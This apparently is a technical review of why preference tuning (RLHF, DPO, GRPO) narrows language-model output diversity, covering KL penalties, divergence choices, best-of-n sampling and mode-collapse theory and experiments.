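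Changing the sampling settings moves a batch along this line. Higher temperatures gave a lower log probability and a higher reward. At a temperature of 1.0, samplers that cut off unlikely tokens gave a higher log probability and a lower reward than unmodified sampling. One result doesn't fit this pattern, because top-p at 0.95 gave a lower reward than at 0.90 despite cutting off less. The proof covers batches from a single distribution, but each temperature produces a different distribution, so the evidence for the pattern across settings is mainly experimental.

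If RLHF had merely lowered the temperature, batches with higher log probability under the reference model would also have higher reward. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.93. This suggests that reward depended on something other than typicality, but output length could also contribute to the result. The log probabilities are totals for whole outputs, so longer outputs score lower, and a reward model may give longer outputs higher rewards. The correlation also comes from one model and only 25 settings, however many batches the researchers resampled from them.

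Tan and colleagues also found that applying these samplers token by token gave almost the same results as applying them to whole outputs. That seems to conflict with Karan and Du, who found a difference of several percentage points. A likely reason is that Karan and Du sharpened base models. An aligned model has so few plausible next tokens that the results of the two methods can differ less.

### What a temperature can reproduce

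Lowering the temperature can produce much of the gain in first-attempt reasoning accuracy that tuning does. On MATH500, a low token-level temperature gave Karan and Du's two Qwen base models 54% and 67% of the improvement that GRPO achieved, and sequence-level sharpening gave them 86% and 87%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3-70B answered 78.0% of science and mathematics questions correctly at a temperature of 0.6, with five worked examples in the prompt, and the aligned version answered 78.5%. Sharpening isn't always enough, since the smaller Llama-3.1-8B base model scored nine points below its aligned version at the same setting.

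Sharpening does much less for a chat assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, the sharpened Qwen2.5-7B won only 8.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. The ordinary base model won 7.1%, which fell to 5.3% with a low token-level temperature. At a lower temperature, a base model may still continue a prompt instead of answering it, and do so more predictably. Answering a question, refusing a harmful request or adopting a particular tone requires the model to prefer outputs that the base model ranks low.

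Lowering the temperature can therefore reproduce only the part of alignment that narrows outputs toward the reference model's most likely answer when raters consider several answers about equally good. This narrowing is the least useful part to keep, since it reduces variety without improving quality. A user can't remove it cleanly with a token-level setting, but a developer can change how strongly training sharpens the distribution over whole outputs, as Soft Preference Learning does.

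## Reward, KL divergence and retained diversity

A larger weight on the KL penalty, β, keeps the policy closer to the reference model but does not always preserve more of that model's variety. Theory only partly supports such an effect, and a well-known experiment found that a larger β preserved less variety.

### The reward–KL curve

The reward–KL curve shows the highest average reward that a policy can achieve at each KL divergence from the reference model. Each value of β gives one point on the curve, the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) that preference tuning aims for. This policy is on the curve because it maximizes the training objective, and another policy with the same divergence and a higher reward would score higher on that objective.

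In the earlier example of four equally likely destinations, where the first has a reward advantage of 0.14, the curve includes these points:

| β | Probability of the first destination | KL divergence (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 25% | 0 | 4 |
| 0.14 | 48% | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| close to zero | 100% | 1.4 | 1 |

Reward rises more slowly as divergence increases. The first 0.1 nats raise the probability of the best destination by 23 percentage points, and the last 0.6 nats raise it by only 15. The curve's slope at each point equals β, the reward needed to justify one more nat of divergence.

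Stopping training early gives another set of points. The policy starts at the reference model, with zero divergence, and moves away during training, so saved copies trace a path of rising divergence. This path can't go above the curve, but it can fall well below it, because training may change the policy in ways that increase divergence without increasing reward.

### Choosing the best of n samples

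Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from the reference model, needs no further training of the policy. Its divergence from the reference model has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the bound, let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. The best of n draws scores below that output only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the output's reference probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over selected outputs, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the bound is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

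The formula is exact if no two draws ever tie. If outputs repeat, the true divergence is smaller. With four equally likely destinations and a strict ranking among them, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.33 nats, while the formula gives an upper bound of 1.84.

Best-of-n can come close to the curve. Suppose the reward model's scores for the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations above the reference average, the rewards are:

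| n | KL divergence (nats) | Reward from best-of-n | Highest reward at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n achieves over 90% of the possible gain in each row, but it requires generating and scoring n outputs for every answer.

### The curves fitted in 2022

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, report that Bai and colleagues found average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues said that their own theory did not yet explain this. One possible explanation is that the reward scores are normally distributed. Multiplying a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence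 of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain in reward is σ√(2·KL). However, real scores may not be normal, and real training may not reach the optimum.

A reward model is only a proxy, so its scores can keep rising after the outputs have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a second, "gold" reward model, whose scores represented the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the earlier formula for RLHF, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants:

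R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the true reward would peak at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and return to its starting level at about 55 nats. Beyond the peak, more training makes the model worse while moving it further from the reference.

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning achieved the same improvement as best-of-n at a higher KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would therefore have given about the same gold score.

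The 2024 study found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence. Correcting for output length changed the curve but did not prevent the eventual decline. All of these curves use pointwise scores on the vertical axis, so any information about diversity must come from the horizontal axis.

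### Why KL divergence need not track diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, since average reward alone favours a single output. But the penalty contains two different quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y) − H(π)

The first is the cross-entropy, which is low when the policy's outputs are likely under the reference model. The second is the policy's own entropy. A policy can therefore keep its divergence low by being varied or by giving outputs that the reference model finds very likely. (Some later training methods weight the two parts separately.)

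Suppose the reference model gives one output with a probability of 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 equally among nine others:

| Policy | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Always the first output | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 1 |
| All ten equally often | 4.06 | 2.30 | 1.76 | 10 |

Always returning the first output removes all variety but gives a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats. Spreading probability evenly over all ten outputs raises the entropy from 0.54 to 2.30 nats and gives a divergence nearly 17 times as large. Two policies with the same divergence can differ in variety. Lowering the first output's probability to 74% and sharing the rest equally also gives a divergence of about 0.10 nats, but the effective number of outputs is about three.

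KL divergence measures lost diversity exactly only when the reference model produces all its outputs with equal probability, in which case each nat of divergence corresponds to one nat of lost entropy. The more uneven the reference distribution, the smaller the KL penalty for dropping every output except the most likely one. Supervised fine-tuning often narrows a model's outputs before preference tuning begins, so the KL penalty may protect diversity least on prompts where little variety is left.

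### Kirk and colleagues' experiment

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity in a controlled study. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then compared the supervised model, an RLHF model trained from it with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

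GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each system's summary with a human-written one. On Reddit summaries, its choices matched human labels 71.7% of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with one another. Best-of-16 beat the human-written summary most often, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model. The order was the same on news articles, which the models had not been trained on.

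For diversity, the researchers drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 for each of 500 posts and applied three measures:

- Syntactic diversity is the share of distinct word sequences, up to five words long, with a correction for length.
- Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between sentence embeddings.
- Logical diversity depends on a model that judges whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

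RLHF greatly lowered syntactic and semantic diversity among summaries of the same post. Logical diversity showed no meaningful difference. A second set of experiments, with an older family of models called OPT, did find a logical difference as well. The scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, were:

| Measure | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, supervised | Different posts, RLHF |
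|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Semantic | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A semantic score of 0.06 means that the 16 summaries had an average similarity of 0.94, so the model gave nearly the same summary each time. Yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as those of the supervised model. With LLaMA, however, RLHF slightly reduced variety across posts. The researchers consider this the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even when the inputs differ.

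Best-of-16 used the same kind of reward model, but its diversity across posts was similar to or higher than the supervised model's on the first two measures. Selecting outputs with a reward model therefore doesn't by itself explain RLHF's drop on those measures. Kirk and colleagues didn't report best-of-16's diversity for a single post, where RLHF's loss was largest. Measuring it would have taken 256 draws per post. The KL bound suggests a moderate loss. If the supervised model chose evenly among 1,000 summaries, best-of-16 would leave the equivalent of about 160 equally likely summaries.

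Kirk and colleagues compared the models' diversity at only one temperature, so the scores don't show how much variety the supervised model would keep if a lower temperature brought its quality closer to that of the RLHF model. In initial tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in diversity between the models, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

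### A larger penalty, but less diversity

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty could restore the lost variety. They trained LLaMA with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but they also lowered diversity among summaries of the same post.

The small KL penalty for dropping rare outputs can't fully explain this loss of diversity. Suppose the supervised model assigns a probability of 60% to each token of a 30-token summary. A policy that always returned that summary would have a KL divergence of about 15 nats from the supervised model. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.8, which a modest gain in reward could outweigh. At a β of 1.0, the penalty is about 15, far more than the likely gain in reward. The best policy at a β of 1.0 should therefore stay close to the supervised model and keep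 most of its variety, so training probably failed to find it.

This experiment therefore shows that raising β did not work as a control in one training setup, but not that no policy could have done better. Kirk and colleagues conjecture that a true frontier exists and that current methods fall short of it, which fits this reading. Best-of-16 adds slight support, since it beat RLHF on quality in summarization without losing diversity across posts.

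### How training estimates the divergence

Training algorithms can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the KL divergence from sampled outputs. The choice of estimator can change what the penalty does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common ones. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are:

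K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 both give the right KL divergence on average, but K3 usually varies less. If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gives it 10%, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. Shah and colleagues showed that a correct estimate of the divergence can still push the model in the wrong direction:

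| Estimator | Where it enters | Average push on the model | Training in their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

("Collapsed" here means that training failed, not that the outputs became alike.) K1 in the loss adds noise but no restraint on average, so raising β doesn't hold the policy closer to the reference model. K3 in the loss is the version that GRPO made popular. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, its push at each step is:

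−Σ π_ref(token) ∇ ln π(token)

This is the gradient of the next-token KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. A GRPO run described as using the usual KL penalty may therefore penalize the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

The tests used mathematics problems and measured accuracy, so they don't show how each version affects diversity. The unbiased version was the most accurate on both mathematics and unfamiliar science questions. Bias probably doesn't explain Kirk and colleagues' result, because they put the penalty in the reward, where the simple K1 estimator is correct on average. Noise could still explain it, since raising β from 0.01 to 1.0 makes any error in the estimated penalty 100 times larger.

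### One target, four divergences

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is known as the reverse KL divergence, and KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint between the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it. In the example with ten outputs, they treat the two extreme policies differently:

| Divergence from the reference | Always the first output | All ten equally often |
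|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.105 | 1.76 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 1.76 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.036 | 0.37 |

Only forward KL rules out dropping an output altogether. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, so it doesn't prevent a policy from collapsing onto one output, despite its reputation as a compromise.

Maximizing reward with the usual KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖p), where π is the policy being trained and p is the best policy for that objective. Developers can keep p as the target and replace KL(π‖p) with another divergence, or they can change the penalty, which also changes the target.

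Go, Korbak and colleagues took the first approach in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023). If a model can represent p exactly, every divergence has the same minimum, so differences between the trained models must come from limits of the model or the training. The researchers tested forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), mostly on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

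Each divergence weights sampled outputs differently. With forward KL, the weight is p(y)/π(y), the output's probability under the target divided by its probability under the current policy. An output with a target probability of 10% and a current probability of 0.1% gets a weight of 100, but it appears only once in 1,000 draws, so training is noisy. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which becomes very negative for outputs that are much less likely under the target than under the policy. The policy learns to avoid such outputs and may concentrate on a few safe ones.

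When Go and colleagues used a target that favoured positive sentiment, reverse KL gave the highest alignment score but low entropy. Across the tasks for which they plotted alignment against diversity, reverse KL and forward KL were at opposite ends, and Jensen–Shannon was always on the frontier. The same order held for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Forward KL sometimes did worse than the others even when they measured success by forward KL, presumably because its training was noisy.

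In one check, the model had the same architecture as the target and so could match it. Reverse KL still caused a sharp early drop in entropy, but the model later recovered and covered the rest of the target. This suggests that some of the narrowing from reverse KL comes from limited capacity or incomplete training, and so may be avoidable. In tests that required a particular word, reverse KL also tended to lower entropy, but the generated sentences were not significantly less diverse.

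### Changing the penalty in DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changed the penalty instead. For a forward KL penalty, the best policy is:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Low-reward outputs lose probability much more slowly than under the exponential formula. If four destinations start equally likely, β is 0.05 and the first has a reward advantage of 0.5, each of the other three ends up with a probability of 0.005% under reverse KL and 2.4% under forward KL.

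The forward KL policy is more diverse, but it also has a lower average reward. Raising β under reverse KL until the first destination has the same probability as under forward KL gives exactly the same policy. More generally, if the reference model gives all its outputs equally often, the reverse KL solution has the highest possible entropy for its average reward, so no other penalty can achieve more entropy at that reward. A different penalty can move the frontier outward only if the reference distribution is uneven or the training is imperfect, both of which are normal in practice.

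To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on human preferences for assistant replies. They drew 25 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. The α-divergences in the table lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1), and distinct word pairs are a measure of lexical diversity:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
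| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Apart from small irregularities, diversity rises as accuracy falls, so the penalties seem to give different points on one trade-off curve. Accuracy appears to be the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. If so, guessing would score 50%, and the forward KL model had learnt little about people's preferences. Such a measure also doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, so raising the reverse KL model's temperature would increase its entropy with no loss of accuracy, even if the text became worse. We therefore can't tell from the table whether any penalty does better than a change of temperature.

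### Rehearsing problems the model can already solve

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report stronger evidence of an improvement, in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), treats easy and hard problems differently:

1. Before training, draw eight answers to each problem from the starting model.
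2. Put problems that it nearly always solves (at least six or seven times in eight, depending on the model) in one set and the rest in another.
3. On the harder set, train for reward with no divergence penalty.
4. On the easier set, ignore the reward and keep the policy close to the starting model, using stored correct answers and either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

With forward KL, the last step amounts to ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers. The researchers compare this to rehearsal because the model keeps training on what it could already do.

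They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark that matched the training data, as well as on unfamiliar queries (Spider) and mathematics. The first column uses the most likely token at every step, and the mathematics column averages several benchmarks with between 8 and 64 attempts:

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
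|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Both versions of DPH-RL beat GRPO in every column, but all the trained models solved fewer Bird problems in 16 attempts than the starting model did. Reverse KL did about as well as forward KL on Bird, and better than no penalty, which doesn't fit Li and colleagues' claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss. Reverse KL was weaker on unfamiliar tasks, especially mathematics.

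The comparison with reverse KL doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because DPH-RL also changes which problems the penalty applies to and uses stored answers. The tests with α-divergences come closer to isolating it. As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of problems solved in 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider, while single-attempt accuracy on Bird hardly changed. This suggests that the divergence matters, but less than the main table implies.

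Rehearsal still involves a trade-off. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon version to every problem instead of only the easy ones, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 attempts, more than the starting model, but its single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's. When they limited the penalty to problems the starting model had solved at least five times in eight, the figures were 74.0% and 60.2%, both better than GRPO's. Changing the amount of rehearsal therefore trades single-answer accuracy against success within 16 attempts, but over much of the range the model beats GRPO on both.

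## Is the tension inherent, or a product of scoring outputs one at a time?

Some tension between quality and diversity is inherent, because once a model gives all of its best outputs equally often, any further variety has to come from worse ones. But aligned models can lose variety well before they reach that point, and much of that loss comes from how developers score and train them.

### The most diverse model at a given quality

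Suppose every output y has a fixed quality score q(y). Of all the distributions with the same average quality, the one with the highest entropy has the form:

p_t(y) = exp(q(y)/t) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(q(y)/t) over all outputs, and t is a positive number. As t increases, probability spreads from the best outputs to the others.

To see why no other distribution does better, take any distribution p with the same average quality m. The logarithm of p_t(y) is q(y)/t − ln Z, so the average of −ln p_t(y) is ln Z − m/t, whether the outputs come from p_t or from p. For outputs from p_t, that average is the entropy of p_t. For outputs from p, it is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖p_t). Therefore:

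H(p_t) − H(p) = KL(p‖p_t)

KL divergence is never negative, so p can't have more entropy than p_t. A frontier therefore always exists when scores are fixed. At each point on it, a small increase in entropy reduces quality by t points per nat, so t is also the frontier's slope.

Suppose a prompt has 100 possible outputs that differ in ways users care about. Raters give 20 of them a 9 and the other 80 a 5. The frontier includes these points:

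| t | Share of outputs rated 9 | Average quality | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to zero | 100% | 9.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 93% | 8.7 | 28 |
| 2 | 65% | 7.6 | 62 |
| 4 | 40% | 6.6 | 90 |
| very large | 20% | 5.8 | 100 |

As in the earlier example with ten possible answers, more variety doesn't lower the average rating until the model uses all of its best outputs equally often. A model that always returns the same output rated 9 therefore lies inside the frontier. Above an effective number of 20, more variety lowers the average only slightly at first. An increase from 20 to 28 lowers it by 0.3 points, while a similar percentage increase, from 62 to 90, lowers it by a full point.

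Real scores rarely tie exactly. If the 20 good outputs had ratings from 8.91 to 9.10 in steps of 0.01, a model that always returned the top one would have the highest average, and any variety would lower that average. But using all 20 equally often would lower it by less than 0.1 points. So the trade-off is, strictly speaking, almost always inherent, but its size depends on how many outputs are nearly as good as the best.

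### Breadth against validity

A different argument for an inherent conflict comes from learning theory and concerns models that must learn from examples which outputs are valid.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) models a language K as an infinite set of valid strings and counts anything outside K as a hallucination. The learner knows only that K is on a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. It sees random strings from K and must then generate new ones. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can produce an invalid string approaches zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen approaches one.

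The main theorem applies to lists that are not "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right language. Most interesting lists are of this kind. The theorem shows that, for these lists, a generator cannot have both consistency and breadth if a computer can check whether it can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this check is possible for any generator that writes one token at a time, which includes today's language models.

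For example, suppose K could be the set of all integers, the integers from −1 upwards, the integers from −2 upwards, and so on. After seeing numbers as low as −1,000, a learner can't tell whether K stops there or continues forever. It can safely generate large positive numbers it hasn't seen. But if it never goes below −1,000, it lacks breadth when K contains all the integers. If it does go lower, it produces invalid numbers when K stops at −1,000.

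The proof is by contradiction. A generator with both properties would eventually be able to produce exactly the valid strings. An algorithm could then find the invalid strings by checking which ones the generator can't produce, and use them to identify K, which the assumption about the list rules out.

The conflict remains even if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, as long as the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Dropping the breadth requirement removes the conflict, because a consistent generator exists for every list. Adding negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, also removes it by making breadth and consistency possible together for every list.

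These theorems do little to explain why alignment reduces variety. Breadth, like recall calculated from supports, doesn't depend on how often a model produces each string. The conflict also arises only with an infinite list of candidates, so it sets no limit for a prompt with 100 known outputs. And preference data includes outputs that people rejected, which act as something like negative examples. Kalavasis and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. On their account, alignment should make validity and breadth easier to combine, so the measured loss of variety needs another explanation.

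They leave open how much of the language a generator must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate, which is the question closest to the practical trade-off. They report that Kleinberg and Wei have since made progress on a related question, with an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

### Equally good outputs

Neither average reward nor an average rating measures variety among equally good outputs. In the example with 100 outputs, every distribution over the 20 best has an average reward of 9. Korbak and colleagues point out that even if training tried every output and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still use only the outputs with the highest reward. They concede that for translation or summarization a user may want only the single best output, but add that a full distribution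 shows how uncertain the model is.

The KL penalty settles how the policy divides its probability among equally good outputs, but it does so by copying the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs under the best policy:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

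If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The same is true with a forward KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model in the example gives one of the 20 good outputs a probability of 50% and splits the rest equally among the other 99. Its average quality is 7.4 and its effective number is 20. Preference tuning with a small β removes the 80 worse outputs and leaves the proportions among the good ones unchanged. The most likely output rises to 84%, and the other 19 share the remaining 16%. Average quality rises to 9.0, and the effective number falls to 2.5.

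The gain in quality did not require the loss of diversity, though comparing the two models might suggest that it did. A model with an average quality of 9.0 could have had an effective number of 20. The tuned model lies far inside the frontier even though training found the exact optimum of its objective. This is common when a checker supplies the reward, because every correct answer then gets the same score.

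If the rewards differ, the exponential turns even a small gap into a large difference in probability when β is small. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 at a β of 0.01 makes the higher-reward one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³.

When the reference probabilities differ as well, β determines which output wins. In one of their examples, an output with a reward of 0.75 has a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another with a reward of 1.0 has a log probability of −5.95. The best policy gives them equal probability only at:

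β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

The model gives more probability to the more common output when β is larger, and to the better one when β is smaller. Adjusting β can therefore change which output dominates, but both stay likely only near a single value of β, which differs from pair to pair.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, namely that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is correct if collapse means that some outputs get zero probability, because the best policy gives every output some probability whenever the reference model does. But an output 10⁴³ times less likely than another will never appear in practice, so the proof doesn't guarantee that users will see varied outputs.

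### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Reward gaps often come from disagreement among raters. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, the reward model's formula for human choices implies a gap of:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy, with a reference model that gives both outputs equal probability, leads to:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

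Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. If 80% of raters prefer the first output, the odds are 4 to 1. At a β of 0.1, the policy raises them to the tenth power, which gives about a million to one. The majority's choice then has a probability of 99.9999%. The policy exaggerates much narrower majorities too:

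| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If people choosing between any two options split in the same ratio as in the survey, and the reference model gives all four options equal probability, a policy trained with a β of 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

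A reward model trained on pooled votes can't distinguish between different reasons for a split among raters. An 80–20 split may mean that four people in five firmly prefer one output, or that everyone finds the two close and picks the same one 80% of the time. The reward gap is 1.39 in both cases, but only in the first is there a minority that would be better served by the other output.

This policy lies on the frontier, unlike the one that copied an uneven reference model, because with an even reference model the best policy is the distribution p_t with reward as the quality score and t equal to β. The problem is its position on the frontier, which depends on β. At a β of 0.1, losing a nat of entropy improves the objective whenever it raises reward by more than 0.1, and developers seldom choose β with this trade-off in mind. Raising β to 1 would match the raters' split in this example, but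 with a real reference model it would also keep the policy close to the reference's good and bad tendencies.

### What training adds to the optimum

So far the calculations assume that training reaches the best policy. The path that it takes can remove further variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with one adjustable logit for each. If training follows the exact gradient of average reward, the probabilities of outcomes i and j change as follows:

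d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here t is training time, and a_i is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, a common outcome gains probability faster than an equally good rare one.

Suppose two good outcomes have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 10%, and a bad outcome has a reward of 0 and a probability of 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying each advantage by its outcome's probability gives 0.20 for the common good outcome and 0.04 for the rare one, so training favors the common one. When the bad outcome's probability has fallen to 1%, the common good outcome is about 33 times as likely as the rare one, up from 5 times. The best policy under a KL penalty would keep it 5 times as likely.

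The same process can delay or prevent an improvement in quality. For example, one outcome might have a reward of 1.0 and a probability of 5%, another a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and a third a reward of 0 and the remaining 45%. Training then reinforces the second outcome eight times as strongly as the first. The better outcome catches up only once the average reward approaches 0.9. By then, it may have become too rare to appear in the limited number of samples that real training learns from.

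Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports a narrower claim. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The probabilities of equally good outcomes drift apart only while the policy still produces something worse. They also state that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty or entropy bonus, but these change the objective and so add terms to the equation. With a KL penalty, there is a single best policy, which keeps equally good outcomes in their original proportions. But if the penalty's weight, β, is small, it pulls the policy back towards those proportions only weakly, and developers may stop training long before the policy reaches them.

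Their experiments suggest that the drift matters in practice. In a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. A policy that took every path equally often would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time. Text has a similar structure, because a model can phrase some answers in many more ways than others.

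GX-Chen and colleagues saw much the same in a language model that earned equal rewards for answering "1" or "2". In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which it had favoured before training. The best policy would have kept the original proportions, so the training process must have caused the further narrowing.

### Small differences that may be real

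One objection is that a slightly higher rating may reflect a slightly better output. If each user sees only one answer, a developer with millions of users might reasonably accept repetition that no single user would notice in exchange for an average gain of 0.1 points in rating. For a question about a drug dose, even a small gain in accuracy could justify giving everyone the same wording.

This defence requires the reward model to measure such differences reliably. Suppose the 20 good outputs are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will then exceed the second highest by about 0.05 on average. At a β of 0.01, that gap makes the top-scoring output about 100 times as likely as the next, so the policy concentrates on one output because of measurement error. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which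 annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. With agreement that low, developers need many votes on a pair of similar outputs to establish which is better, and preference datasets often have only one per pair.

### Disagreement that may be noise

Amplifying a majority can also be useful. If raters disagree because some made mistakes, a policy that matched the split in their votes would reproduce the mistakes, while one that followed the majority would mostly avoid them. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used. They note that much of this disagreement may be random, and suggest this as one reason why their method worked best at a setting between ordinary preference tuning and exact proportionality.

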